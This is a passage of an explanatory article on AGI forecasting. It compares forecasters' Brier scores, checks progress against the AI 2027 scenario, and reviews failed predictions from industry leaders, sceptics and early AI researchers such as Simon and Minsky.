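|---|---|
| AI can't solve new kinds of puzzle | Refuted by ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 |
| AI can't build a model of an unfamiliar environment | Refuted for simple games |
| AI can't find knowledge that nobody has written down | Refuted in mathematics |
| AI needs far more data than people do | Standing |
| AI is unreliable where nobody can check its answers | Standing |
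| AI can't invent important new concepts | Standing, though tests are few |

Data is the clearest case. A child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), around 150,000 times as much. Astra learns a new game quickly, but only after broadly similar training, and Chollet's formula counts all of that experience. Sceptics and optimists can therefore disagree about how efficient the same performance was. Nobody knows how to convert the head start that evolution gives a child into words of text, either.

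Small models show how well AI performs without an enormous training set. Mithil Vakde, who calls learning from few examples the most important problem in AI, trained one from scratch on only about a thousand puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. Vakde reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the model solved 44% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% in ARC-AGI-2. By December, another small model trained from scratch had scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, according to Faisal. Small models are also improving quickly, but they remain far behind the large ones.

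Inefficient learning may not delay AGI much where data is plentiful. A company can train a model once and then run millions of copies, so training it on far more text than any person could read can still be worthwhile. Inefficiency is a more serious problem where data is scarce. A new employee can learn an office's unwritten habits in a few weeks, but no company has a trillion words about those habits to train a model on.

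The mathematical proofs also say little about reliability. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in only one attempt out of a hundred. If a computer can check proofs, the company can run 500 attempts and keep any that pass. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^500 = 0.993

Without a checker, someone who asks once has a 1% chance of getting a correct answer, and asking 500 times leaves them unable to tell which answer to keep. So a model could solve problems that no mathematician had solved and still be a poor source of legal advice. This fits Marcus's expectation that AI will do best where answers are easy to check, and Ryan Greenblatt found the same pattern in software.

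Long jobs make the problem worse. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't notice or repair its mistakes, completes a 100-step job only 37% of the time. Agents now correct many of their own errors, which is one reason METR's time horizons have grown. But the ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based and follow fixed rules, and mistakes in them harm nobody. A hospital or a business negotiation is unfamiliar in more ways, so good results in the games are only modest evidence that an agent would be reliable there.

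### Williams and responsible AI scepticism

The philosopher Dan Williams accepts most of this progress but doubts the earliest forecasts. Williams describes a "superintelligence perspective" that many people in AI share. According to this view, AI will automate most of the work of improving AI within a few years. That will quickly produce systems far better than any person at virtually every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Williams disputes only how fast and how large these changes will be.

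He calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic does not dismiss language models as fancy autocomplete, deny abilities they plainly have, or confidently predict that deep learning is about to stop making progress. Nor does a responsible sceptic assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce, so the position excludes the view that AGI is impossible. A responsible sceptic may doubt current methods, but can expect AGI later than the industry does even without those doubts.

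One of Williams's reasons is that the superintelligence perspective predicts the largest and fastest change in human history within a few years, and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Suppose someone gives this prediction a 1% chance, then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if it is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. That person should no longer ignore the prediction, but should still think it is probably false.

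The answer depends heavily on the starting figure, which will be very low for someone who thinks of the claim as "the greatest transformation in history, starting soon" and much higher for someone who thinks of it as "AI keeps improving at its recent rate for two more years". Both descriptions are fair, but the second covers only the growth in ability. Transforming the world soon afterwards requires further steps, and the history of slow adoption gives more reason to doubt those.

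Williams says he knows of no conclusive argument for scepticism. He thinks the best ones show at most that AI will improve itself more slowly, that superintelligence will be less powerful and more uneven, and that its effects will be more gradual. Responsible sceptics therefore have to admit that their opponents might be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. Ege Erdil, for example, expects full automation later than the AI Futures Project does, but still takes its early dates seriously.

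## How the forecasts have scored so far

Most AGI forecasts can't be scored yet because their dates haven't arrived. But many of the same people made shorter-range forecasts about AI, and enough of those dates have passed to compare how accurate the forecasters were.

### The Brier score and the 2022 tournament

Forecasters usually score a probability with the Brier score. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

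Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Lower scores are better, and forecasters can expect their lowest score when they report the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% can expect to score 0.21 by forecasting 30%, but 0.30 by forecasting zero.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Former medallists graded its proofs, while the Olympiad's organisers certified the same score for a Google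 DeepMind model, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters' score is (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

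A single event doesn't prove that 2.3% was unreasonable, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about one time in 43. But the tournament also asked about three language-model benchmarks, and AI did better than expected on all of them. The table treats each result as a yes-or-no question.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
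| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY (long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four resulted from better language models, so they are closer to one observation than to four, and a single result favours the experts by a factor of only two to four.

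The table also includes only things that happened, so a person who answered "100%" to everything would have a perfect score. Across all 38 questions that had come due, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Experts had been too hopeful about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air than was, and the experts were again further off. Perhaps experts expect more from their own field than outsiders do, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in climate technology.

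Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

### Todd's comparison

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. In October 2026, he checked his own forecasts and other people's. He found that superforecasters and the public had most underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

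| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
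| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. He thinks his main mistake was to assume a rate of progress halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued. This fits the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that people do no better than a rule that extends the current trend. However, Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

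The institute's data support Todd on AI benchmarks, but over the whole tournament the difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts was not statistically significant. Superforecasters were also no longer predicting slower progress by spring 2026, when their median forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of the year was slightly higher than the experts'.

The phrase "almost everyone" in Todd's title also leaves out a group that did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports forecasts by 421 people of what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. They were recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

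| Measure at end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

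These forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The survey gave an outdated revenue figure, which explains part of the revenue error. But even if they had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the more optimistic respondents would have tripled it to $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 forecasters for 2025. In January 2026, her median forecast for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March, a new model had already reached about 12 hours. Cotra had lost confidence in her forecast and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

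Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared AI researchers' forecasts for the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey with what had happened about six years later. It judged their timing "just right" overall, but they did much worse on mathematics.

### Mathematics

In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median date for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. AI did so about 28 years earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI produced a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November a mathematician found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The survey forecast can't be given a Brier score, because a median doesn't show how likely the researchers thought a solution in 2026 was.

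Other forecasters were closer but still far off. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, according to a copy of the question page that showed just 17 forecasters. That question is harder to satisfy because it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Todd had put the chance by December 2027 at 7%, which gives a Brier score of 0.86. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

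In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about points in a plane. In a commentary in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician predicted that progress would not soon level off and that AI would solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked. Four months later, the prediction had proved correct. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, published on Schneier on Security after the same result, called AI "nowhere near as capable" as experienced academic mathematicians, a judgement that was out of date for proving difficult theorems before the year ended.

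How well AI does at mathematics depends heavily on the test. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) infers from scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time. Yet it also reports that only ten of FrontierMath's 49 open problems had been solved by autumn, five of them by AI alone. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) chose 68 open problems in advance and gave each model $300 to spend on each problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

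| Test | Share solved |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath, questions with known answers | 94% |
| FrontierMath open problems, by AI alone or with people | 20% |
| Preselected open Erdős problems | 3% |

A forecaster who predicted "AI will solve half of hard mathematics problems by 2026" could be right or badly wrong, depending on which row is used to score the forecast. The 3% is still impressive, because no human would solve most of these problems either, and each solution cost about $10,000. But the Erdős test measures only problem solving. Many mathematicians consider finding the right question harder, and there is no agreed way to score that.

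### How closely reality has followed *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes one possible future, so it has no probabilities to score. Its creators instead measure how fast real events are moving compared with the scenario. At 65% of the scenario's pace, for example, events that take 12 months in the scenario would take about 18 months in reality.

When Lifland and Kokotajlo first graded the scenario in February 2026, they estimated that overall progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, though results varied widely between predictions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Time horizons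 grew at 104% of the pace implied by the group's model, but at only 66% of the pace shown on its published graph, which contained an error.

By July a preliminary update had raised the overall figure to 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%. Part of this rise may come from the group's decision in August to drop the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, when progress on SWE-bench had been slow. The figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figures, which is somewhat reassuring because it was scoring its own forecasts.

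The August grading also found a clear miss. In the story, China's government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority, but the group saw no sign of this. The story was roughly right that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind, since one measure put the gap at seven. In November, METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic put the speedup five months ahead of the story's schedule, after months of running behind it.

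The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches almost the opposite conclusion from data on the work people give AI inside OpenAI and Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates from benchmark scores that the leading 80% time horizon in September was 26.7 hours. For real tasks, the figure was about 12 minutes at OpenAI, which is 133 times shorter, and about nine minutes at Google. He adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario or METR's trend would predict.

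Critics have replied to Naam that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. These objections are fair, but impossible tasks could explain a hundredfold gap only if there were a great many of them. *AI 2027* can therefore be close to schedule on benchmarks and revenue but far behind on the everyday work it describes.

Time horizons are also an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and count equally in a grade based on doublings.

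### Failed claims by leaders and sceptics

By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five of the 12 it tracks. It counted only the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal as correct. Among the four misses, Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025, Sam Altman had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

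One success in five is a poor record, but the site collects "the loudest" predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. The misses also differ. Amodei got the date wrong, but the trend was in the direction he predicted, and by October 2026 AI was writing most of Google's production code. Altman said only that agents "may" join the workforce, which is hard to score without a probability. Radiologists were still working five years after Hinton's deadline.

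Todd suggests that leaders' six-month predictions come true in six to 18 months, which is a useful correction for claims like Amodei's. Nobody has tested it on longer-range predictions. If delays grow in proportion, AGI predicted to arrive in three years would take three to nine.

Sceptics have been just as clearly wrong. Marcus wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (July 2024) that generative AI "will soon flame out". OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from about $6.4 billion at the end of that year to $100 billion by July 2026. Todd also notes that Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

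Marcus did better against broader claims. He had offered Musk a million-dollar bet against the end-of-2025 forecast and would have won it. In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* (2025), he rejected a prediction that AI would do Nobel-calibre science within a year, partly because human scientists still chose the research goals. The proofs of 2026 are of that calibre, but people chose the problems. His record suggests that sceptics are more reliable when they doubt that AI will soon do everything than when they predict that it won't do a specific thing.

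Some predictions are less likely to fail because they require less than the arrival of AGI. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, includes one from the journalist Kevin Roose that a company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. OpenAI's "AGI era" announcement came close to fulfilling this, but correctly forecasting a claim doesn't show that the claim is true. The collection also quotes the physicist Anthony Aguirre as saying humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines, and it's hard to think of an event that would prove him wrong.

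Overconfidence is common on both sides. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people to answer questions about AI with ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about AI's rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so different that no result could fall inside more than half of them. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini reports similar overconfidence on every question.

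### Economic effects

Cautious forecasts have been most accurate about the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there have been none.

A forecaster could underestimate AI revenue by half and still be right that the national statistics would hardly change. Even if all of OpenAI and Anthropic's $100 billion in revenue had come from American customers, it would have been only about 0.3% of a $30 trillion economy.

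Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Revenue is the main evidence against the claim about usefulness, since customers presumably pay for AI because they find it useful. The lack of economic effects is weak evidence for a late AGI date, because it is consistent with an early date too. Todd expected the economy to carry on much as normal for a while and still saw a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

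### Simon and Minsky

Confident predictions of human-level AI are almost as old as the field. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (*Operations Research*) that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion 39 years later, in 1997.

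Simon went further in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, predicting that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Machines still can't do all the work that people can. He was more careful about the economy, arguing that people would keep working where their advantage over machines was greatest.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

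These men knew as much about AI as anyone at the time, so their mistakes are a good reason not to accept a date just because an expert is sure of it. But those mistakes don't show how often such experts are wrong, because people remember these forecasts for being wrong. Many of their colleagues were more cautious. When the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972 about when human-level machines would arrive, most of the answers were split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

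Today's forecasters also have years of measurements across hundreds of tasks, which Simon and Minsky lacked. But forecasts still rely on the weak step in the old predictions. Simon and Newell's program had proved theorems in logic, a neat problem with answers anyone could check, and they expected programs to handle the rest of human thought in much the same way.

METR's latest tests suggest that this step remains uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's collection. AI kept improving quickly on tasks whose answers a computer could check. But when models had to design new tests for AI, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains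 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Short-range accuracy and long-range dates

There is little evidence that the people who forecast benchmarks best are also the best guides to AGI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and opinions about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Those opinions aren't forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In Epoch AI's survey, which came closer to testing such forecasts, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected it later.

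People can agree on future benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil differ partly over how much progress towards AGI a high score indicates, so several more years of accurate benchmark forecasts might not settle their argument.

More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83. If he hasn't, both will score below 0.01, which will barely distinguish them.
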